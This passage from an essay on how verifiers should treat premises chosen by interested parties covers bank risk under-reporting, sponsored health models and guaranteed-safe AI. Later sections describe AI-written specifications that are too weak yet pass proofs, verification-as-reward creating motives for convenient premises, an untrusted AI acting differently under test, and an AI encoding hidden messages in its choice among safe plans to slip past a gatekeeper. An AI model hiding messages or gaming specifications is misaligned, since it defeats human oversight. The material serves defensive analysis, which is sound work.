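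Low estimates can also arise without intent. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic estimate is likely to offer the best terms and win the business. The supervisor then sees mostly estimates that are too low, even if every bank is honest. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that it is the full explanation. An overoptimistic bank should charge less interest, yet banks charged more on the loans with the lower estimates, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%. The difference also appeared between loans to the same company. However, the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and had to reconstruct them from repayment patterns and company accounts.

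A supervisor should raise the reported estimates in either case. It needs to know which explanation is right only if it wants to punish the bank or predict what the bank will do next.

### Trading losses that exceed the bank's own forecast

Banks also use their own models to set the capital they hold against trading losses. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is the amount that a bank expects its losses to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If losses exceed it much more often, the bank's figure was too low, however much risk the bank chose to take.

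Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports by 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate bank would exceed its figure about 0.63 times a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, but this conceals large swings:

- From 2002 to 2006 they averaged 0.09.
- From 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis, they averaged 1.52.
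- From 2010 to 2013 they averaged 0.15.

When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk 1.17 more times in the following quarter, which is over twice the sample average. This comparison allows for permanent differences between banks and for events that affected all of them in a given quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that the increase corresponds to reporting value-at-risk about 20% too low.

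The most serious rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, so they lost capital and their models failed at about the same time. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the rule that a bank with more than four excess losses in a year faces extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank already bound to pass that limit has less to lose from further excess losses, but its model is probably not much worse than that of a bank just below the limit. Banks with two or three excess losses in the past three quarters averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while those with four to seven averaged 2.48.

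This jump is consistent with strategic under-reporting, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 observations in the sample fall in the range just above the limit, and a bank with six recent excess losses may well have a worse model than one with two. The results also come mainly from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues excluded it and again allowed for differences between banks and quarters, the effect of capital was indistinguishable from zero.

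A bank has to assume how volatile each market will be, and its value-at-risk should rise after a turbulent year. It rose less at banks with little capital, as one would expect if those banks were choosing convenient volatility figures. The evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.08), and it is indirect because the researchers couldn't see the banks' models.

Before the crisis, banks' losses exceeded their figures only 0.09 times a quarter, about a seventh as often as they would have if the figures had been accurate. This suggests that interested parties do not always choose estimates that make them look better. Begley and colleagues think the wish to avoid scrutiny may help explain the banks' caution. If so, the banks behaved like a pump firm that leaves some room for error because it expects an inspector to measure its sensor.

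A year of trading is a severe test of a bank's reported value-at-risk. If the figure is accurate, the bank has about an 89% chance of exceeding it on four or fewer of 250 days. If daily results were independent and normally distributed, a bank that reported a figure 20% too low would exceed it on about 3% of days and have only a 10% chance of four or fewer such losses. Real losses cluster, which makes the test worse at distinguishing accurate figures from understated ones. The test also comes too late to deter a bank that needs to save capital now and expects to be able to raise more by the time of the penalty.

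### Sponsored models in medicine

Health services often decide whether to pay for a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the patient's health. Analysts usually have to model costs and benefits after the clinical trials end. Suppose a drug costs $40,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and gives each patient an extra half a QALY during the trial. The drug costs $80,000 per QALY gained if the benefit stops there, but $40,000 per QALY if the analyst assumes that patients gain another half a QALY afterwards.

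In a 2022 *BMJ* study, Xie and Zhou used a registry of cost-effectiveness analyses published between 1976 and 2021 to compare those sponsored by industry with the rest. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critical commentary on cost-effectiveness models, reports that they found 8,192 analyses, 2,437 of them sponsored by industry. Of the sponsored analyses, 78.7% put the cost below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65.4% of the others. About nine in ten in each group relied on a model.

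If the sponsored and unsponsored groups had studied equally good treatments, and sponsorship could only improve a result, about one in six of the favourable sponsored results would have been unfavourable without a sponsor. But companies probably sponsor analyses of products they expect to look good, which would produce a gap even if every analyst were impartial. The unsponsored analysts may also have had their own interests, so their results are not necessarily the right benchmark.

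*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, an earlier review, reduces the first problem by covering only statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. It reports that every company-sponsored analysis found the company's own statin cost-effective, even against competing statins. The companies can't all be right if each claims that its statin is better value than the others, so differences between the products are unlikely to explain all of these conclusions. Companies may still have declined to publish analyses with unfavorable results, in which case the bias would come from selection after the analyses were done.

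These comparisons concern results and can't show how much of the gap came from the assumptions. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* comes closer, because it also compares methods. Of 150 cancer studies, companies had sponsored 44, wholly or in part. These were 2.56 times as likely as nonprofit-sponsored studies to be cost-minimisation analyses, which compare only the costs of two treatments and assume they work equally well. That is a strong assumption, and it suits a company whose product is cheaper but not clearly as good. It can also be reasonable, for instance when trials have shown that the treatments are equivalent. Companies and nonprofits also sponsored studies of different kinds of technology, which may account for some of the difference in method.

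Nearly half of the 150 studies contained no sensitivity analysis, so their readers had no way to see how much the result depended on a convenient assumption. Sponsored and unsponsored studies did not differ significantly in this respect.

### Inference from silence

The German and medical evidence suggests that an audience should often adjust an interested party's figures. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do so when the interested party says nothing. In their laboratory game, one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. The first player earned more if the guess was higher, and the guesser knew this. If unraveling worked, guessers would assume silence meant the lowest number.

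Players revealed high numbers and kept quiet about low ones. Many guessers were not skeptical enough about silence, even though they knew the other player's incentive and the game involved only one number and no complicated model. They became more skeptical after repeated feedback about the numbers players had withheld.

### Advisers who explain the data

An interested party can also show the audience all the data and tell it what they mean. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this with participants who played financial advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company, which had changed its chief executive once. The investor had to estimate the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent a "narrative" of three claims: when the change took place, the chance of success before it, and the chance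 afterwards. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind he had.

In one illustration, the company's true chance of success is 66% until a change in year 6 and 50% after it. The adviser claims that the change came in year 3 and raised the chance from 33% to 72%. This story can fit the record better than the truth. Suppose the company succeeded once in the first three years, three times in the next three and twice in the last four. If the year of the change is counted as part of the old chief executive's tenure, the probability of this record is about 0.14% under the true process and 0.22% under the adviser's story.

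Investors' estimates moved in the direction the adviser wanted, even when investors knew that the adviser had no information beyond the public record. Narratives that fit the record better were more persuasive, including when the experimenters improved the fit themselves. Advisers seemed to expect this, because they adjusted their account of the past to support what they wanted investors to believe about the present.

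In one decision, investors saw the true process alongside a story written by a human adviser and had to choose which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because ten years of results are too few to reliably tell the truth from a story written to fit them. But an investor who considered how the adviser had arrived at the story would have had reason to discount its good fit.

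Barron and Fries tried to protect investors by telling them exactly what the adviser stood to gain, by nudging them, or by giving them private information. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. An audience that learns of a conflict of interest knows which way to correct an estimate, but not by how much, and still lacks a better account of the data. A competing account had more effect on the advisers. When it fitted the record well, they improved the fit of their own and made less biased claims.

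### Choosing between rival models

Giving an audience several models helps only if the audience weighs them sensibly. Burkovskaya and Starkov summarise two experiments on how people handle competing models. Aina and Schneider found that people do not follow Bayes' rule when weighing models by their fit to the data, and that many rely only on the best-fitting model. Ambuehl and Thysen studied people choosing between causal interpretations. When participants couldn't identify the correct one, some relied on fit, while others reasoned from the worst case.

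A pump example shows how much these habits can matter. Suppose the firm and an independent engineer interpret the same bench tests differently, and the regulator initially finds both models equally plausible. Under the firm's model, the test results have a probability of 0.12 and the sensor has a 0.95 probability of staying within 1% (A2). Under the engineer's model, those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60. By Bayes' rule, the firm's model gets a weight of 0.12/0.22, or about 0.55, so the probability of A2 is about 0.79. A regulator that used only the best-fitting model would say 0.95, and one that assumed the worst would say 0.60.

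A persuader can produce a slight advantage in fit, like the firm's, by trying several models, so a regulator that relies only on the best fit is especially easy for a firm to influence. Worst-case reasoning protects against this, but it also leads the regulator to reject some good pumps. Kendall and Oprea found in another experiment, cited by Burkovskaya and Starkov, that building one's own model is hard work, which may be why people fall back on such shortcuts.

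### Expert verifiers

Experts who check formal proofs should do better than laboratory participants because they have training, see many cases and can usually ask questions. The German bank supervisors had all of these advantages. They knew that banks wanted low estimates, they examined every model before approving it, and the rules required banks to test their models against actual defaults each year. The estimates were still too low in every year of the study.

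Behn and colleagues offer several reasons. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models and assessed them one at a time, while the researchers could pool all the banks' records. A single portfolio contains few defaults. If a bank estimates a default probability of 0.38% for each of 1,000 independent loans, it should expect about four defaults a year if the estimate is accurate, and about five if the true probability is 0.54%. But even a bank with an accurate estimate would have five or more defaults in about a third of all years, so a supervisor can learn almost nothing from one year's count. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, and those rates suggested that banks knew of the risk.

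Training can't make up for information a verifier doesn't have. The supervisors may also have been too close to the banks, or have tolerated low estimates to encourage lending. Behn and colleagues think it unlikely that supervisors tolerated the low estimates for this purpose, because regulators later seemed surprised and unhappy about the under-reporting. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig say that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion. They also favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that does not depend on the bank's risk estimates.

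Some of a proof verifier's work is easier than a bank supervisor's. A proof checker can settle whether the argument is valid, and one reliable measurement of a 2% error refutes the claim that a sensor's error never exceeds 1%, whereas one default can't refute a bank's estimated default probability. But a biased premise matters more in a proof. A bank whose estimate is 29% too low has a capital requirement that is somewhat too low. If a pump firm understates its sensor's maximum error by the same proportion, claiming 1% when it is really 1.4%, a proof that assumes 1% doesn't apply to the pump.

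Other premises are much harder to check. A regulator can't run 250 daily trials of "no intruder's command ever reaches the software". A record of successful approvals doesn't show that a premise is sound either, as with the assumptions about pilots that the FAA had long accepted before the 737 MAX accidents. The guessers who learned to distrust silence got direct feedback, but a pump regulator seldom gets any about a premise, because a pump with a poor sensor may never harm anyone. If the software tolerates larger sensor errors, a regulator could approve twenty pumps on false sensor premises, see no overdoses, and trust the next firm's 1% figure too much.

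## World models and specifications chosen by AI developers

A proof about an advanced AI system may need premises about how patients, power grids or markets respond to what the system does. These premises are much harder to test than a pump's sensor, which a regulator can test on a bench.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs three components:

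- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The third component is a tool that produces the guarantee, and the developer may well run it. "Proof tool" is a clearer name for it here because "verifier" already refers to the regulator in the pump example.

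Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Such a proof could show that a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list, but not that the sequences it accepts are harmless. The proof tool has to approve each output before it can affect the world, so nobody needs to understand the AI that produced the output. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

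Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overapproximate those effects where feasible. A developer that leaves a harm out of the specification therefore no longer has to model what causes it.

They rank ways of producing each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
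|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
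| 4 | Models formally verified against the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to represent some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and humans audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The world-model levels mostly describe how somebody produced and checked the premise, which bears more on how probable it is than on how strong it is. For example, an audited model in which nurses always answer an alarm within two minutes is a stronger premise than an unaudited one that differs only in allowing ten minutes. Level 0 has no world model because nobody has written the assumptions down, and Level 5 has none because the proof doesn't need any assumptions.

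### Who chooses the premises

Dalrymple and colleagues think that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. They think the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. They point to other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state every assumption in its safety assessment so that the regulator and the public can challenge it.

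Public deliberation might decide that an AI system for dosing patients may seriously harm at most one patient in a million. Somebody still has to choose the proof's premises, which means defining "seriously harm" using the variables in a world model, specifying how those variables behave, and estimating how often the model is wrong. The developer is the obvious candidate, because it knows the system best and has to produce the proof.

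As with the German banks' default estimates, a strict limit on risk may constrain a developer very little if the developer chooses the model that calculates the risk.

A right to challenge assumptions helps only if the challenger can find the doubtful ones and propose better ones. A regulator could easily dispute an assumed sensor error of 1%, but would find it harder to dispute one equation among thousands in a model of human physiology, especially if the developer has most of the data.

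### What each choice could reveal

Suppose the pump firm adds an AI system that sets the infusion rate for each patient. To prove that the system is safe, the firm has to make several choices it didn't face with the sensor.

#### Which variables to model

The model could include a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, or only the weight. If the firm leaves out other medicines, the proof assumes that they don't affect safety. The firm may have left them out because it found an interaction between medicines that made the proof fail, or because leaving them out is the usual practice.

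Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, says that world models learned from data often leave out operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. For example, a driving model may have learned that poor visibility goes with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes as visibility gets worse. An omission that most developers make is weak evidence about any one of them, even if it makes all their guarantees less useful.

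#### How much behaviour to leave open

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest using what computer scientists call nondeterminism, which here means listing a set of ways a person might behave without saying how likely each one is. The proof must then hold for every behaviour in the set, so a larger set means the proof assumes less about people.

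The firm can treat patients' bodies in the same way. During a constant infusion, the concentration of a drug in the blood rises until it reaches

infusion rate / clearance,

where clearance measures how fast the body removes the drug. Suppose the AI system can't measure either the concentration or the clearance. If the firm assumes that every patient's clearance is at least a fraction k of the average, it can prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit L by keeping the rate at or below L × k × average clearance. The average patient then reaches a concentration of at most kL. With k = 0.5 this is half the limit. With k = 0.1 it is a tenth, which may be too little to work.

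If the treatment works only when the average patient reaches 40% of the limit, no firm can set k below 0.4. A regulator that knows this learns nothing about a firm from its failure to cover patients with clearance below 0.4, although those patients are still at risk. A firm that sets k at 0.7 could have chosen a lower value and covered more patients. It may have data showing that hardly any patients fall below 0.7, or it may have wanted a higher dose to make the treatment look more effective.

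#### Which harms to specify

A pump that never delivers anything would satisfy a specification that forbids only overdoses. Adding a minimum dose takes one more inequality, so a regulator has reason to ask why a firm left it out. Nobody knows how to specify everything a patient could want, so the firm doesn't need to explain that omission.

Developers often have to replace a vague concept such as harm with something measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm in normal use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. If the specification counts pain relief as adequate whenever the patient reports no severe pain, the AI system could satisfy it by sedating patients until they can't report anything. The regulator can infer little about the firm from its need for a substitute, but it could infer more if the firm passed over a better substitute that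 was just as easy to measure.

#### The time horizon and the model's error rate

World models are sometimes wrong, and the chance of an error grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a proof that covers n steps. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

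If the AI system adjusts the pump every second, n = 10,000 covers just under three hours. For this n, the bound is 0.37 with ε = 0.0001 and 0.90 with ε = 0.00001. A developer can turn a poor guarantee into a fairly good one by claiming the lower error rate, without changing the system or the proof.

A regulator can distinguish the two error rates only with data. To be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.0001, it would need to see about 30,000 independent steps without an error, and for 0.00001 it would need about 300,000. Steps from the same patient are hardly independent.

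The formula also holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − nε, which is still 0.90 for the lower rate but zero for the higher one.

A developer with a poor model can also keep the bound high by choosing a shorter time horizon. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is still 0.90 after about 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes. A short horizon may therefore be a sign that the developer doubts its model over longer periods.

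A finite horizon may also be a sensible precaution. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the proof tool approves it again. But ten consecutive runs of 1,000 steps have the same overall bound as one run of 10,000, unless something improves between runs, for example if a blood test is used to correct the model. Defenders of the approach also suggest pairing the AI system with a simple backup controller. The proof then has to show only that the backup could still take over safely during the next few steps, but it assumes that the backup itself is safe.

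A regulator should treat a short horizon as evidence that a firm's model doesn't stay accurate for longer only if a longer horizon was feasible. Suppose half of all firms have a model that stays accurate for a day. When proofs covering a day are feasible, 80% of these firms and 10% of the others submit one, and the rest submit a proof that covers an hour. Given a one-hour proof, the probability that the model stays accurate for a day is 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18. If no available proof tool can handle a whole day, every firm submits a one-hour proof and the probability stays at 0.50.

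### Whether the world models can be good enough

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for such proofs to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every way of making AI safe, since each relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it. They add that an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model.

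This is a good reply to someone who thinks another method could ensure safety without assumptions, but it doesn't show that a world model's assumptions are the most credible ones available. Testing assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests, and a verifier might find that assumption either more or less probable than a particular model of human physiology.

Defenders also argue that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if the model doesn't specify the actual temperature. A sound overapproximation contains only claims of this kind, so it can allow for many things that nobody can predict. But a model that allows for too much may make it impossible to prove any useful system safe, as with the clearance of a drug.

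#### Dickson's objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code but not the landing. One analysis attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

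Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, researchers would need data on the body's initial state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

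Defenders reply that a safety proof doesn't have to predict the course of a disease. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to model whether any of its proteins could get it through the membrane of a human cell. Because this test overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Another suggestion is for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, so that the proof has to show only that the machine makes nothing else. The crucial premise is then that the listed sequences are safe, and the board, rather than the manufacturer, chooses it.

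These replies answer much of the objection about viruses, but not Dickson's example of a chatbot that spreads misinformation. The chatbot's words could reach anyone, and he doubts that misinformation has a clear definition. Critics have asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would even look like. Defenders concede that guaranteed-safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, but expect it to work better for power grids and supply chains, which people understand well enough to model.

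Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Defenders suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Until a verifier has those, it has to accept another premise from the developer, that this is the system the developer proved safe.

#### Hatfield-Dodds's objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification but thinks some papers overclaim. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of guaranteed-safe AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". A developer still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would prefer that people work directly on the threats by asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

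A proof can show that a system handles every threat in the world model, which an informal discussion can't, but a verifier still needs somebody to identify the threats first. Moving the problem into a world model helps if the model is easier to examine than the AI system, but not if it is so large that nobody can tell which assumptions the developer chose for convenience.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a large AI model has far too many internal parameters to reason about formally. Defenders largely agree, but answer that the proof concerns what the AI proposes to do, not how it works inside.

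### The change of direction at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than he expected. He thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway, so ARIA decided to broaden its toolkit for modelling and proof to cover areas such as software and hardware.

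Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the toolkit, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will need to audit these most carefully. The programme is therefore looking for tools that find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and for ways to let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risk. It is still unclear who may legitimately set that level of risk.

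Easier proof search also changes what a verifier can infer from a premise. If looking for a proof from A1 takes an afternoon, a firm that offers only A2 has probably tried A1 and failed. But the firm could also try hundreds of premises in that afternoon, and a large search makes the successful proof weaker evidence. A planned feature of ARIA's toolkit could help by recording a project's dead ends as well as its successful paths. Ammann describes this as a way for many AI agents to work together, but a regulator with access to the record could also use it to count the premises a developer tried. The count would be complete only if the developer did all of its searching inside the system.

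### AI systems that write premises

AI systems already write specifications and formal premises as well as proofs. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that when an AI agent meets an unfamiliar situation, a language model should write both a specification and a program that serves as the world model. A proof tool would check one against the other, and the language model would then revise them and try again. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

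#### Specifications that are too weak

Programmers usually write a specification in two parts. The precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what must be true of its output. An AI can make a program easier to verify by strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition. At the extreme, as *VerusEval* (2026) explains, any program satisfies a specification whose precondition is never true or whose postcondition is always true.

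*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both faults. A short program swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that excluded valid inputs such as "+". The model's postcondition covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would have passed. The checking software accepted this specification, and it would also have accepted one that required nothing.

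Stronger models make subtler mistakes of the same kind. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. It checked only that the two numbers weren't both even, which lets through 3 and 6. For another problem, it required the output to be a valid rectangle but not the best one. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and a correct one in different attempts at the same task. The program passed verification every time, and only tests with known answers exposed the faulty postconditions.

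Completely empty specifications seem to be rare. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a model that writes verified programs:

- 60 specifications were weaker than the reference answer.
- 51 could not be verified.
- 4 were trivial.

A proof checker would have rejected the 51, and a simple test would have found the 4. But many of the other 60 programs passed verification, and the researchers detected the problem by comparing them with a reference answer, which a regulator usually won't have. Without one, it is hard to judge whether a specification is too weak because, as *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) points out, a program has no single correct specification. *POSTCONDBENCH* therefore tests whether a specification rejects faulty versions of the program. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) used a similar test, and an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored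 only 0.26 out of 1, although 89% of its statements were valid code.

#### Premises that contradict each other

In an example from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), an AI translated an entry in a mathematical reference work into Lean. The translation passed a faithfulness check, which translated it back into ordinary language. A later review of the proof showed that two of the theorem's premises contradicted each other, which made the theorem vacuous, much like the students' requirements for the microwave oven.

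The researchers now replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the premises are contradictory. They warn that none of their checks is perfect. This one can miss contradictory premises if the proof never uses the contradiction.

A false premise can also come from a respectable source. The formal proof in *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) originally assumed several published results. An AI agent found that two of the sources contained incorrect claims. The researchers then proved the borrowed results, one source at a time, so readers no longer had to assume them.

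#### Why the surviving errors favour the prover

AI systems also write statements that can't be proved because they are false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three that passed several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and suggesting more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples. In another case, an AI mistranslated a puzzle about four primes so that they had to add up to both 17 and 190. The proving system in *Ax-Prover* (2025) identified the mistake and proved the statement false.

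Errors that make a statement false attract attention because the proof fails. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove produces a successful proof, so nobody has an obvious reason to look again. Suppose an AI with no motive to mislead makes 50 mistakes of each kind. The proof checker stops the 50 that made statements false, and the 50 that remain all make the system look safer than it is.

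Training could also give an AI something like a motive to choose convenient premises. Delgrange suggests using successful verification as a reward when training the language model that writes the specifications and world models. An AI rewarded whenever a proof succeeds has the same interest as the pump firm, unless something else penalises such premises. His agents would also collect new experience of the real environment, which could expose a false world model but might not expose a weak specification.

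*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its AI not to add premises or weaken the claim, and to leave an honest statement unproved if necessary. The instructions describe wrong or trivially true statements as the number one failure mode.

A verifier can give the same AI a thousand problems with known answers, which it can't do with a firm, and count how often the AI chooses an unnecessarily strong premise. It can then estimate the likelihoods that the pump regulator had to guess. The estimates are reliable only if the AI behaves the same way in the test as in real work.

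### Limiting what an untrusted AI can convey

An AI that behaves differently when it matters could also misuse its freedom to choose among correct answers, for example by hiding a message in its choice. Suppose it plans a patient's infusion for the next 24 hours, and two rates are equally acceptable in each hour. It can then choose among 2^24 safe plans, or nearly 17 million, so its choice can carry 24 bits, enough for three letters of ordinary text, to anyone who knows the code. Every plan satisfies the specification, so the proof tool would approve the one that carries the message.

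Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI propose requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. With N acceptable answers and the option to decline, it could convey up to log₂(N + 1) bits. For the infusion, the firm could make the answer unique by asking for the plan with the smallest total dose that still relieves the patient's pain, and by giving a rule for ties.

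Proving that an answer is unique can be much harder than proving that it is correct, so defenders would also accept a weaker requirement that limits how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry, though not to one bit. Even one bit per question adds up over many questions, and an AI could do harm by declining to answer at the wrong moment. The AI can also choose among many proofs of the same answer, so the gatekeeper should pass on the answer and withhold the proof.

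Requiring a unique answer does not stop an AI from choosing its premises. An AI that could pick any of the 120 sensor premises described earlier could convey nearly 7 bits through that choice, even if each premise led to a unique plan. It could also steer the result by picking a premise that leads to a particular plan. The requirement therefore works only if people fix the world model, the specification and the rule for ties before the AI begins.

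## How a skeptical verifier should update and what to ask for

The regulator has to use the firm's proof and its choice of A2 to estimate the probability that the pump is safe. It can then approve the pump, refuse it or ask the firm for more. The regulator could interpret the choice using at least three rules. The content rule is to judge A2 on the evidence about sensors and ignore who chose it. The worst-case rule is to assume the worst about the firm that is consistent with its submission. The weighing rule is to list the possible explanations for the choice and weight each by its probability.

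### What each rule requires

A verifier can apply the content rule without knowing how firms behave. If A2 has a probability of 0.90 and a pump with a worse sensor has an even chance of respecting the limit, the rule gives P(S) = 0.95 whatever the firm tried before. The rule gives the wrong probability when the firm knows something about the sensor or the software that the regulator can't find out.

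Economists apply the worst-case rule only to what the sender could have shown but didn't. Taken literally, the rule would reject every conditional proof, because a proof from A2 doesn't rule out a bad sensor. The regulator would keep its own estimate for the sensor but assume that the software fails as soon as the error exceeds 1%, since a firm with more tolerant software could have offered a proof from A1. P(S) is then 0.90. To apply the rule this way, the regulator must know which proofs the firm could have offered at little cost and which decision the firm wants. The rule is unfair to a firm that never tried a proof from A1 or couldn't afford to.

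Preparing for the worst can also make a verifier easier to manipulate. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes a policymaker who must decide whether to treat patients, using data from a researcher who favours treatment. The full data show that 25% of patients would do well without treatment and 12.5% with it. If the researcher withholds which of two groups each patient belongs to, the policymaker knows only that at least 5% would do well without treatment and at least 10% with it. Judging by the worst case, he chooses treatment, although every figure he saw was accurate.

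Rosenthal proves that a researcher can get a policymaker to take any action, whatever the truth is, exactly when all the actions have the same worst case. Knowing her motives may not help him, because she can choose a disclosure that would have suited her equally well in every situation consistent with the data. He then learns nothing more from her choice.

A regulator deciding whether to approve a pump is safer if it knows what will happen when it refuses. The possibilities it considers always include the truth, so accurate data can't persuade it to approve a pump that is worse than refusal. It loses this protection if refusal would leave patients using an older pump whose safety is also uncertain.

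The weighing rule can allow for habit, confidence and failed attempts, but it requires an estimate of how often each kind of firm makes each choice. A regulator with poor estimates can get a precise but wrong answer. The regulator may also discount the firm's claims too little, as audiences in laboratory experiments often do.

### Interested parties who compete

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between people who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Such a decision-maker can apply the worst-case rule to a single party. Competition is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed.

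They also find that competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker wants to advance the parties' welfare. Otherwise, the decision-maker may need both competition and skepticism.

A rival pump manufacturer that gains from a refusal could tell the regulator about wireless tampering even if the regulator had never heard of it. But if the rival's own pump has the same weak interface, neither firm wants to raise the subject, even though they compete for customers.

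The rival doesn't have to be able to prove everything it knows. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) shows that all the information can come out even when the parties can prove very little. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies informed parties who speak in turn to a decision-maker who knows little about their preferences or strategies. If the decision-maker knows that their preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough, because someone always has a reason to correct a mistaken inference. A rival that has never opened the pump would not be informed, so the verifier could infer little from its silence.

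### A procedure for the pump

Without a well-informed rival, the regulator can apply the weighing rule in four steps:

1. List the premises the firm could feasibly have used for this pump.
2. Estimate how likely each kind of firm would be to choose the premise it offered.
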